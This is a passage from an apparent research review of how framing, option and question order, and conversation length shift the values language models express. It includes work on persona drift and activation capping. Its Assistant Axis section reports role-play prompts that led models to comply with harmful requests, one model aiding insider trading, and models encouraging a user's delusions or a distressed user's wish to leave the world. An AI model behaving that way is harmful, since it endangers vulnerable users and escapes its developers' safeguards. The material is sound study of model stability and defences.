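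"Subjective" is also Trhlik and colleagues' own label for the questions, and they did not measure how divided each model was. Their data could support a better test by showing whether the choices closest to 50–50 in the neutral context shift the most. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for a similar relationship in much older models and did not consistently find it.

#### Why was the most capable model the most sensitive?

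The larger models generally had more significant shifts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, had the most in both experiments, and Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest. The consideration-sampling account doesn't really predict a trend in either direction. In a simple version of the account, a more capable model draws on more reasons and gives steadier answers, but a frame can still shift an answer that draws on many reasons. A simulator theorist can explain the trend more easily by saying that a better model has learned more about how Reddit posts differ from school essays.

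However, Claude may not have been more sensitive. Significance tests find more differences in models with less random variation. In the utility experiment, outcomes moved by an average of 2.6 places between contexts for Claude and 2.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, though more of Llama's movement could have been noise. Claude's exchange rates did vary more, and noise alone would not obviously explain that. This is weak evidence for any general trend, because there were only five models and they differ in much more than capability. Framing QA found the opposite pattern within model families, but there the larger models were less influenced by false suggestions about facts.

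#### Changed preferences or changed expectations?

The effect also appeared without written reasoning. When Trhlik and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B answer immediately, 41 of 60 comparisons between contexts were significant, up from 22 with reasoning. Part of the increase came from more consistent answers, and the gap between northern and southern countries varied less across contexts than before. Qwen's exchange rates also varied less without reasoning. If considerations explain these shifts, the context must be able to affect those considerations before the model writes anything.

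The reasoning the models did write varied with the task. In news articles, they usually announced a winner just after the midpoint, while in vlog scripts and the neutral context they tended to wait until the final third. The neutral prompts produced the most hedging, such as "perhaps" and "might". These are differences in style, and nobody has counted which reasons the models gave in each context. Trhlik and colleagues have released the text, so other researchers could compare the reasons for choosing the same country in a vlog and a news article.

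Trhlik and colleagues say they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. Someone who asks for a Reddit post presumably wants one that Reddit users would enjoy, and a model could pick Brazil for that reason without preferring it any more than before. One test would be to keep the Reddit format but state what the user wants, such as a post that defends an unpopular choice. Researchers could also let the model finish the post and then ask, in the same conversation, which country it would choose if nobody were going to read the answer. If it went back to its neutral choice, the post was probably written for its audience. If it still chose Brazil, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might only be staying consistent with its post.

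## Does changing the order of questions or options change the answers?

Models often answer differently when the same options or questions appear in a different order. The consideration-sampling account doesn't explain the effect of option order, because an option's position or letter is not a reason to choose it. The account could explain the effect of question order, because an earlier question can bring up reasons that bear on a later one. But the model's earlier answer also stays in the conversation, so the effect may instead come from the model keeping its later answer consistent with it.

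### Options and their labels

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models, especially the small ones, tended to favour whichever option was labelled A. After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were almost evenly spread on every question, including whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. An even split on such a question suggests that the models were barely using its content, rather than that they were ambivalent.

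Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but GPT-4's answers were still closer to an even spread than to the census results on 19 of the 25 questions.

The researchers also shuffled the letters separately from the positions, so that option B could come first. In the older base models tested this way, letters had a more widespread effect than positions. The researchers suspected that the models favoured "A" because so many English sentences begin with it. When they replaced the letter B with I, which they thought was an even more common first word, small models preferred I. With less distinctive letters, such as R and S, the letter bias weakened somewhat but the position bias grew.

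Under the consideration-sampling account, position could affect which reasons come up if a model thinks of arguments for the first option before it gets to the second. That is possible for a model that reasons in writing, but it can't explain a preference for a particular option letter.

Order still affects later models' answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its label. Either change often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's apparent cultural leaning can therefore depend on which end of the scale comes first. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026)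 reports a larger average shift of about 0.20, but for versions of one small model, Phi-3-mini.

The direction of the bias varies. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues in which almost all of 18 models favoured later options. GPT-5-mini, as mentioned earlier, leaned towards the first option in one format and the last in another. Order effects also occur beyond letters and scales. Wasson and colleagues (2026) found that swapping two stories usually changed the moral rankings.

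An order effect does not always overturn a study's conclusion. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, reordering the options changed all six models' choices, so the exact percentages were unreliable. But none of the three new orders made the models' choices resemble those of the 100 people who did the same tasks.

### Questions in the same conversation

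*QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, lets researchers ask the questions one after another in the same conversation, all in one prompt, or each in a new conversation. Earlier questions can affect later answers in the first two formats but not in the third.

Kang used the first format to test one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 18 pairs of two-option questions, mostly from old opinion polls. The model answered each pair in both orders, and its first answer stayed in the conversation when it answered the second question. Kang measured how much the chance of a "yes" to each question changed when that question came second instead of first.

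The shifts for the two questions added up to more than 30 percentage points in 14 of the 18 pairs and less than 3 in the other four. The largest shift for a single question was 99 points. By comparison, in a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when interviewers asked about him first, and 57% did when interviewers asked about Al Gore first.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the model and people. In all but one of the pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% most of the time. A small influence can completely reverse such an answer, but in a population it would change only a few people's minds. The shifts also had no consistent direction. Of the 22 that exceeded 10 points, 9 were towards "yes" and 13 towards "no".

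Some of this apparent question-order effect depended on the option labels. Thirteen of the pairs used the letters A and B, and Kang ran each of them with both assignments of the letters to the options. In one pair, from a 2008 poll, the two shifts added up to 146 points with one labelling and 3 with the other. The questions were the same under both labellings and should have made the same considerations salient, so salience alone can't explain an effect that nearly disappears when the letters are swapped.

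### Does the earlier question matter, or the answer to it?

The model in Kang's experiment always answered the first question before it saw the second, so either the question or the answer could have caused the shifts. Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of the answer in *Written Once, Read Differently*. Armstrong gave 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding, then inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and kept everything else the same.

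That one word changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in a very small one. In 15 of the 22 models, a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely in most pairs. This can still be consistent, because someone who has just called chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby.

The direction of the effect could also depend on the instructions. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model Kang tested, was told to answer as a survey respondent, a first "yes" made a second more likely in 12% of pairs, compared with 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant. A simulator account can allow for this, since two characters may treat their earlier answers differently. Salience alone is a less natural explanation, because the questions and inserted answers were the same under both instructions.

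Armstrong also compared the models' internal activity after "Yes" and after "No". Part of the difference was the same for questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups. Removing this shared part left at most 17% of the effect in any model. If the first answer worked mainly by bringing up reasons about chess, removing something shared with questions about food should not have eliminated most of the effect. The shared part looks more like a general yes-or-no signal. Removing it also changed how some models answered single questions.

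This is evidence against salience as the explanation for the effect of the *answer*. It is only weak evidence about the effect of the earlier question, because both versions included that question and any reasons it made salient would cancel out of the comparison. Many of the questions were also about classification rather than values.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of showing a model an answer depends on whose answer the prompt says it is. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm, each with a position on it. The models generally moved further towards the position when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment than when the prompt attributed it to the user or another AI.

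*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a similar difference. A model tended to stick with an earlier answer that it could see, but not if the prompt said that the answer came from another model. It then chose a different answer 33.2% of the time when the earlier one was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. An answer should bring up much the same reasons whoever gave it, so these results suggest a pressure on the model to stay consistent with its own answers.

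#### Separating the two effects

An earlier answer can matter a great deal without causing any overall order effect. If question A comes first and the model says "yes" to it with probability $p$, the chance of a "yes" to question B is

$$P(B) = p\,P(B \mid A\text{ yes}) + (1-p)\,P(B \mid A\text{ no})$$

Suppose question A asks whether people should be free to argue for unpopular ideas, and question B asks whether moderators should remove a post. The model says "yes" to B 50% of the time when asked B alone, 30% of the time after saying "yes" to A, and 70% of the time after saying "no" to A. If it says "yes" to A half the time, the overall figure for B is still 50%, and comparing the two orders would show no effect. If it says "yes" to A 90% of the time, the figure for B falls to 34%.

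Armstrong's experiment measures the gap between the 30% and the 70%, and Kang's measures the gap between the 34% and the 50%. If question A affected the answers to B only by bringing up free speech, the figure for B might be 30% whichever answer the model had given to A.

Neither experiment included the earlier question without an answer. A fuller design would ask the same pair in both orders, in one conversation and in separate ones, and would vary what the model sees before the second question:

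| Before question B | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model's answer without any carryover |
| An unrelated question and the model's answer | Whether answering any question first changes the result |
| Question A, with an instruction not to answer it | Whether the question alone is enough |
| Question A and the model's own answer | The usual question-order effect |
| Question A and the opposite answer, presented as the model's own | Whether B follows the answer that the model appears to have given |
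| Question A and an answer from someone else | Whether the answer has to be the model's own |

The human experiment with communist reporters has the same ambiguity, because people had always answered the first question. With a model, researchers can remove or replace that answer. But the model could still work out an answer to A internally without writing it, so the third condition would not completely rule out consistency as an explanation.

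### Do fresh conversations solve the problem?

Starting a new conversation for each question prevents earlier questions from affecting later answers, which no survey of people can do. According to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), this is already the usual practice among researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents. The order of the options within a question can still affect the answer.

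People's answers to related questions tend to be correlated. Asking a model each question in a fresh context can remove this correlation, because the model can't use one simulated answer to inform the next. *SCBO* (2026) therefore groups related questions and lets later answers build on earlier ones. This makes sense for predicting what a particular person would say. But in a study of a model's own values, consistent answers under this format may only show that the model read its previous answers.

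Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, found signs of this trade-off when they gave personality tests to seven older models, with the answer options in three different orders. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score under all three orders for 12% of the items when each item had its own conversation, and for 59% when earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. But keeping them there also moved its personality scores far from those it got when answering each item separately. The order of the questions made little difference to the two GPT models but a significant difference to Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

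Researchers who need to keep the questions together can randomise their order, which spreads the carryover over many sequences but doesn't remove it. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Gemini filled in a questionnaire about media use as 1,144 invented people. Randomising the question order reduced the average error relative to a real survey from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Every bias kept its direction, so question order explained only a small part of the overall error, although it affected some individual questions much more.

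### What counterbalancing can hide

The standard remedy for option-order effects is counterbalancing. *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, for instance, reversed the answer scale for half of the samples. But averaging over the two orders can make very different models look the same.

Suppose that two models must choose between removing a post and keeping it. Neither has any preference between the two, but model Y strongly favours whichever option comes first. The preference and the position bias can be combined on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance and larger numbers mean a higher one:

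$$\ln\frac{P(\text{remove})}{P(\text{keep})} = v \pm b$$

Here $v$ is the model's preference for removal and $b$ is its position bias, which counts as positive when "remove" comes first and negative when it comes second. Model X has $b = 0$ and model Y has $b = 3$. For both models, $v = 0$ with the plain wording and $v = 1$ when the prompt calls the post "unsafe".

| | "Remove" listed first | "Remove" listed second | Average |
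|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, plain wording | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model Y, plain wording | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Model X, "unsafe" | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Model Y, "unsafe" | 98% | 12% | 55% |

With the plain wording, both averages are 50%. Model X is unpredictable whichever option comes first. Model Y would repeat its answer 91% of the time in a fixed order, but would nearly always reverse it if the options were swapped. The averages don't show this difference, so someone who saw only them might call both models ambivalent and expect both to give unstable answers.

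The averages also distort the framing effect. The word "unsafe" changes the two models' preferences by the same amount, but the average rises by 23 points for model X and only 5 for model Y. The position bias keeps Y's answers so close to 0% or 100% that the word can change them only slightly. A researcher who compared only the averages could wrongly conclude that Y is harder to influence.

Reporting the results for each order separately avoids both mistakes. It also lets other researchers average the log-odds instead of the percentages, which gives the same change of 1 for both models. That correction works only if position shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, and a real model's position bias might depend on the question.

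In Kang's experiment, swapping the letters A and B reversed the effect of question order for one pair of questions. With one assignment of the letters, the two answers disagreed 56 points less often when the first question of the pair came first. With the letters swapped, they disagreed 92 points more often in that order. The average is an increase of 18 points, which is far from both results.

A model that reverses its choice when the options swap places must have a preference that is weak compared with its position bias. If model Y had a preference of $v = 6$, for example, it would choose removal at least 95% of the time in either order. Mazeika and colleagues similarly suggest that always picking A can be a way of expressing indifference.

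Adding a neutral option tests indifference more directly. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model chose "no preference" every time. On a four-point scale without one, it favoured some countries over others. The differences between countries may therefore be slight leanings that appear only when the model has to choose. Or the model may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer to such a question. Neither scale settles which explanation is right, so the results from both are worth reporting.

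### How many orders and wordings?

The number of possible orders grows quickly, from two for two options to 120 for five. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* used every order for questions with up to six options, but at most 50 orders for OpenAI's models because of the cost. Rotating the list so that each option appears once in each position takes only five prompts for five options. This balances position but not which options are next to each other.

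Averaging over paraphrases works in a similar way. If a researcher uses $m$ wordings and repeats each one $r$ times, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{mr}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the spread between wordings and $\sigma_r$ is the spread between repeats of the same wording. Suppose that the true rate of "remove" differs between wordings by about 10 percentage points, and that each answer is close to a coin flip, so $\sigma_r$ is 50 points. One wording repeated 100 times has a typical error of about 11 points. Twenty wordings repeated five times each need the same number of answers but have a typical error of about 5.5 points. Further repeats of a single wording could never bring the error below 10 points.

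The formula assumes that the wordings' effects are independent and average out to zero. If all twenty paraphrases list "remove" first, they share the same position bias, and averaging does not cancel it, so researchers also need to vary the order within each wording.

Averaging also makes sense only for wordings that are supposed to mean the same thing. Neutral paraphrases usually qualify, and they affected the country rankings in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* much less than a change of task did. But if some prompts stress harm and others stress free speech, the average depends on how many of each the researcher wrote. A test of the consideration-sampling account measures the difference between those two groups, which averaging them together would hide.

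## Do longer contexts make expressed values more or less stable?

The consideration-sampling account makes no prediction about length until we know what the extra text contains. Suppose that a model has ten equally salient considerations on an issue, eight "for" and two "against", and answers with the majority of three independent draws. It then reads a text that adds ten more considerations, and draws nine times instead of three. These invented figures show the results for three texts of the same length:

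| Considerations the text adds | Share "for" afterwards | Chance of answering "for" | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reading) | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| Eight for, two against | 80% | 98% | 96% |
| Five for, five against | 65% | 83% | 72% |
| Ten against | 40% | 27% | 61% |

Extra text makes the model's answers more consistent only when its mix of considerations resembles the one the model started with. The balanced text makes this model less consistent because it moves a lopsided mix closer to even, and drawing more considerations doesn't make up for that. A much longer text arguing against the model's initial leaning would eventually make the answers consistent again, but on the opposite side. Irrelevant text adds no considerations, so it should have no effect however long it is.

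The effect of context length is hard to isolate in real conversations, because longer ones usually also have more turns, more of the model's own earlier answers, and more text between the original instructions and the final question. An experiment on length has to hold all of these fixed.

### Is length alone enough?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models did 13.9 to 85% worse on mathematics, question answering and coding as their inputs grew, although they could still retrieve the relevant information. Performance fell even when the researchers used whitespace as padding, or masked the padding so that the models could attend only to the relevant text.

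*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that masking isolates the effect of length, because masking leaves long gaps between positions, and such gaps never occur in training. With 32,000 tokens of context, retrieval accuracy was 96 to 99% when neutral filler was visible and 48 to 54% when the researchers masked it. But visible whitespace cut one model's accuracy to 36% at only 4,096 tokens, so some padding lowers accuracy by itself.

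Those experiments measured task performance, but studies of choices and moral judgments suggest that text can shift an answer without supplying any argument. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), neutral text raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 percentage points compared with no text. Zhang (2026) reports in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that emotional but irrelevant stories and images could shift moral judgments by over 30%. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that even gibberish, which contains no consideration that could explain a shift, significantly changed some of Llama 3.3 70B's preferences.

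One-sided content had much larger effects than neutral text. *Reading Too Much into Context* compared model choices after reading Reddit opinions on opposite sides of an issue, and found differences of 28 points on remote work, 40 on energy and 56 on housing. This comparison should largely cancel out any effect of merely reading about the topic, whereas comparing a model's answers before and after a long conversation does not.

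### Stable profiles, fading characters

In *Stick to your Role!*, an early study of values and conversation length, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Each model chatted about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with a copy of itself that played a user, then answered a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They asked each item in a separate copy of the conversation, so the answers couldn't affect each other.

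Kovač and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. *Ipsative* stability is high if a model ranks the ten values in much the same order after a chat about chess as after one about a poem. *Rank-order* stability is high if the characters a model plays keep much the same order on a value whatever the topic. For example, Gandalf would score above the same characters on benevolence after either chat.

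After three messages, the ipsative correlation was 0.84 for the steadiest model, an instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, but only 0.17 for the base version of Llama 2 70B. Rank-order stability was lower. For Mixtral, it was 0.43 with Tolkien characters and 0.50 with real people. For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite correlations of 0.57 among children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 among adults followed from age 20 to 28.

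Longer conversations affected only one of the two measures. When Mixtral played Tolkien's characters, its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.15 after 43, with almost no decline after 35. Ipsative stability stayed the same at every length, both for Mixtral playing characters and for the most stable models when they played no character.

Both results make sense if the characters drifted towards the same set of values, which is what Kovač and colleagues found. Each character then has a stable profile, but little separates one character from another. If $B$ is the true variance between characters and $N$ is the noise, the correlation is roughly

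$$r = \frac{B}{B+N}$$

A fall from 0.42 to 0.15 with the same amount of noise means that the variance between characters shrank by about three-quarters.

The consideration-sampling account can explain the steady profiles, since chess and grammar supply few reasons to prefer one value to another. It explains less about why the characters converged. On a simulator account, the instruction to play Gandalf makes up less of the evidence about who is speaking as the context grows, so the model returns to its default character.

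The ipsative result is also weaker than it sounds, because the correlations compare different topics at the same length. If forty messages moved a model's values in the same direction whatever the topic, the correlations would not show it.

### Persuasion and long reading

Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, studied repetition and interaction in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, they first asked each model ten times about each of 1,613 scenarios that set two values against each other. The chosen action changed at least once in 0% of scenarios for GLM4-9B, 0.4% for Mistral 7B, 27% for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.3% for Llama 3 8B.

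After a model chose an option, a second copy of it argued for the rejected one for up to nine rounds. Llama 3 8B changed 91.9% of its choices after one round. Mistral 7B kept its choices most often. In general, models either kept their answer throughout or changed it at the first challenge, so later rounds changed few answers.

Random variation can't explain Llama's 91.9%, but the cause could be either the argument or the pressure of being challenged. Du and colleagues compared each later answer with the model's first answer. A neutral conversation of the same length, or a bare request to reconsider, would have been a better control. Llama's first choices were also inconsistent. When the researchers switched the content of the two options, it picked the same action only 36% of the time.

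Larger models' stated positions also change as context accumulates. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models from different developers debate moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests for ten rounds. In separate tests, models answered 51 political questions before and after either reading up to 80,000 words by or about political figures or researching such figures on the web. The table shows how often their stated positions changed.

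| Model | Debate | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |

The debate figures aren't directly comparable with the others because they cover different questions, including safety requests on which the models had disagreed from the start. The main baseline was again the model's earlier answer. GPT-5's 1.7% after web research suggests that its answers varied little at random, but there is no similar evidence for the other models.

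Geng and colleagues also tested readings of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. With progressive texts, answers tended to shift early or not at all, perhaps because the models' answers already leaned progressive. But a longer extract from a conservative book also contains more conservative arguments, so these results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

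In a further experiment, Geng and colleagues tried to find out which content changed the models' positions. For each of ten political topics, they masked the sentences in a text that were most similar to the topic. Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of these cases after reading the full conservative texts, and in 83 to 90% with up to 200 relevant sentences masked. The researchers conclude that the broader framing of the text drives the shift, rather than information about the topic.

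This seems to count against the consideration-sampling account, but the reverse test makes that less clear. When Grok read only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed its position in 77% of cases, and with fifty sentences, the rate returned to 90%. Either part of the text alone seems to have been nearly enough to change Grok's position. The similarity measure could also miss reasons that never mention the topic, such as a general case for limited government, which bears on gun control. Each percentage is also based on only thirty cases.

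### Five turns or fifty?

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) varied the number of turns more directly. Twelve models made yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments. The earlier judgments were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. With earlier judgments in the context, a model's most common answer differed from its answer in a new conversation in 15.3% of cases.

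On average, five turns had the same effect as fifty. The shift was 13.5 percentage points on items where the model had been most uncertain and 4.1 points on items where it had always given the same answer. Both the consideration-sampling account and trait accounts predict this difference.

Content mattered more than length. In a follow-up with two small models, Temkit replaced fifty balanced judgments with fifty factual questions, such as the capital of France. The shift on code reviews fell from 30 points to 5 in one model and from 45 to 18 in the other.

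The direction of the shifts is harder to explain, because opposite considerations should have moved answers in opposite directions, but all three kinds of history moved them towards "yes". By Temkit's own formula, a history of mostly "no" made "no" 11 points less likely, a balanced history made it 10 points less likely, and a history of mostly "yes" made "yes" 5 points more likely. Token probabilities from two of the models show the same pattern on code reviews. Temkit instead describes a pull towards the prevailing verdict, with "no" pulling harder.

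Another of Temkit's experiments placed five "no"-heavy turns at the start, at the end or throughout a fifty-turn conversation, and found no difference between the three placements. This doesn't rule out a recency effect, because the other 45 turns were balanced judgments, and balanced judgments alone shifted these two models by about as much. The five turns may have had no effect in any position.

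In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 57 long, real sessions, mostly of people using coding agents, stopped them at several points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. In the control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of matching length. A model might reply that it has no preferences after the filler, but just answer "Python" after a real session.

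A judge model rated, from 0 to 3, how closely each reply matched the usual assistant manner. In one very long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler text. Across all 57 sessions, the gap for the main model tested was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. The size of this gap is uncertain because ratings from five judge models differed on whether the average gap was positive or negative.

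Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so the kind of text seems to matter more than its particular content. A coding session could give a model reasons to like Python, but a change of character more easily explains why the model stops disclaiming preferences.

In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers told two models at the first turn either to value benevolence strongly or to reject it strongly, and the effect of the instruction diminished over 100 turns. *Drift No More?* (2025), however, reports that drift levelled off in both synthetic and realistic conversations. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), only 1.9% of the personas that GPT-4o played changed their overall value position after their first two conversations. The larger change was between the profile that researchers assigned and the values that the persona first expressed.

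### The Assistant Axis

The studies so far infer a change of character from what models write. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They worked as follows:

1. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and to answer 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
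2. They averaged the model's internal activity over its answers in each role, leaving out answers in which a judge model found too little sign of the role.
3. They did the same for the model's default Assistant.
4. They subtracted the average of the roles from the Assistant's average. The result is a direction in the model's activity, which they call the Assistant Axis.

The roles themselves varied mainly along a similar direction, with consultants and reviewers near the Assistant's end and bards and ghosts near the other. Much the same direction exists before post-training. When the researchers pushed two base models along it, the models wrote more often as helpful people such as therapists and consultants.

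Lu and colleagues then tracked each model's position on the axis over conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that the model's position depends on what the user has just said rather than on how long the conversation has run, although a user's latest message also depends on what came before it. The movement was also reversible. In one example, Qwen first played a broker who helped with insider trading. After a series of ordinary requests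 for explanations, it moved back towards the Assistant and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

#### Limiting the movement

To stop a model from moving too far, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*. If $h$ is the activity at one layer of the model, $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

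The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's position on the axis. If the limit is 5, the method leaves a position of 7 unchanged but raises a position of 2 to 5 by adding enough of $v$. The researchers set the limit near the Assistant's usual position and applied it at several layers at once.

When prompts told Qwen and Llama to play a character who would comply with harmful requests, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 88% of the time across the three models. If the uncapped rates were similar here, roughly a quarter to a third of responses would still be harmful with capping.

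There is less evidence about long conversations, only a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about a conscious AI, and the capped model responded more cautiously. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, and the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

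#### Character or considerations?

These results fit a simulator account well, because the axis comes from differences between characters, and moving the model along it changes the model's behaviour while the prompt stays the same. The results also fit the persona selection model's claim that a conversation can still shift the Assistant after post-training.

The consideration-sampling account could explain the strong effect of the latest message. A message from a lonely user may make reasons for comfort and loyalty salient, while a request for a checklist doesn't. Capping might then work by making reasons for caution salient again. But reasons specific to one question can't easily explain why the same axis also predicted behaviour on an unrelated one. Models that had moved further from the Assistant while answering an innocuous question in some role were more likely to help with a harmful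 request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

Both accounts could be right if the character determines which reasons come up. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to track the activity that represents particular reasons, such as a user's safety, while holding the model's position on the axis fixed. Lu and colleagues measured harmful behaviour and identity rather than views on contested issues. A model could drift far from the Assistant and still give the same answer about abortion.

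### What steadies a long conversation?

Starting a new conversation is the most reliable way to remove the influence of an old one, and Temkit recommends it for judgments with serious consequences. It requires more computation, because the software can't reuse its processing of the earlier text, and the model loses the information about the task that the old conversation contained. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, a real coding history helped models choose the right details for their next action when the task was the same. Researchers who test a model only in new conversations also measure only how it answers in those, which may not be how people use it.

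Summarising keeps more of the task but doesn't reliably remove the drift. Coding agents often replace a long history with a summary to save space. Ding and colleagues checked 169 of these replacements and found an average change of 0.03 points on their 0-to-3 scale, a size they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The summary presumably preserves enough of the session to cause the same drift, while losing detail the user may need.

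Another option is to remove the model's own earlier replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced them with the word "Acknowledged" in conversations where users revealed a task bit by bit. On a subset of these conversations, scores rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word to match the original length raised scores by 0.068, so the benefit came from removing the content rather than shortening the conversation. The average gain over all the conversations was 0.027, and replacing a single reply usually made no difference. A developer would have to know which replies to remove, and nobody has shown that the method makes expressed values more stable.

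Repeating the instructions takes little text. *Drift No More?* found that reminders of the goal lowered the level at which drift settled. Ding and colleagues restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all models with an exchange of about 78 tokens. That exchange included a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which comes close to dictating the answer to a question about its favourite language. A reminder like this before a values survey would make the answers steadier by supplying them.

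Capping acts on the model's activity and leaves the conversation intact, but it requires access to the model's internals, so users of closed models can't apply it themselves. Developers have to find suitable layers and limits for each model. Lu and colleagues have not tested it on reasoning models or the largest commercial ones. Capping also holds the model near one character, which is useful if the Assistant's values are the ones the developer wants but would hinder a novelist who needs a convincing villain.

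## Do the reasons a model writes down decide its answer?

Reasoning traces allow a more direct test of the consideration-sampling account than answers alone, because researchers can read the reasons, change them and let the model continue. If the account applies to written reasons, calling a post "unsafe" should make reasons about harm appear more often in the trace, and those reasons should make the model more likely to recommend removal. If the wording changes the answer without changing the reasons, or if the answer stays the same whichever reasons the model writes, then the written reasons don't produce the framing effect, though considerations inside the network still could.

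Reasons and answers can agree even if the reasons didn't decide the answer. If a model's answer of removal was already fixed before it wrote anything, it would probably still write about harm, much as Zaller and Feldman's respondents may have been defending a choice they had already made.

### Reasons that match the answer

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer and colleagues had models make choices with no right answer, between two numbers, two common American first names or two invented city names. Each set had about 200 items. Every pair appeared in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, for 20,000 comparisons per model and set.

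The models shared several preferences. All five picked the larger number 70 to 79% of the time, and the name that was more popular for babies born in 2020 65 to 75% of the time. Another language model then listed the factors in the reasoning traces. For names, these often included sound, cultural associations and how modern a name seemed, and the factor rated most important varied with the wording of the question.

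That fits the account's first claim, although some wordings arguably changed the question. When asked which name it "would put first", the model overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically.

The study doesn't test the second claim, because Blumer and colleagues did not add or remove any reasons. Recent popularity raised a name's chance of winning even in pairs chosen to differ in little else, so the traces that cite modernity point to something that does affect the choice. But a name's modernity could lead the model to choose it and, separately, to write the word "modern".

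*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models' explanations with their choices in six classic moral dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug for a dying spouse. Judge models placed the explanations on Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The stage of the explanation was fairly strongly associated with the chosen action (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, some models gave high-stage explanations for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of a lower stage.

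They call this mismatch a failure of logical consistency. The mismatch is weak evidence of such a failure, because Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and someone at a given stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it. It is also hard to tell from the stages which considerations mattered, since 86% of the explanations were at the top two stages.

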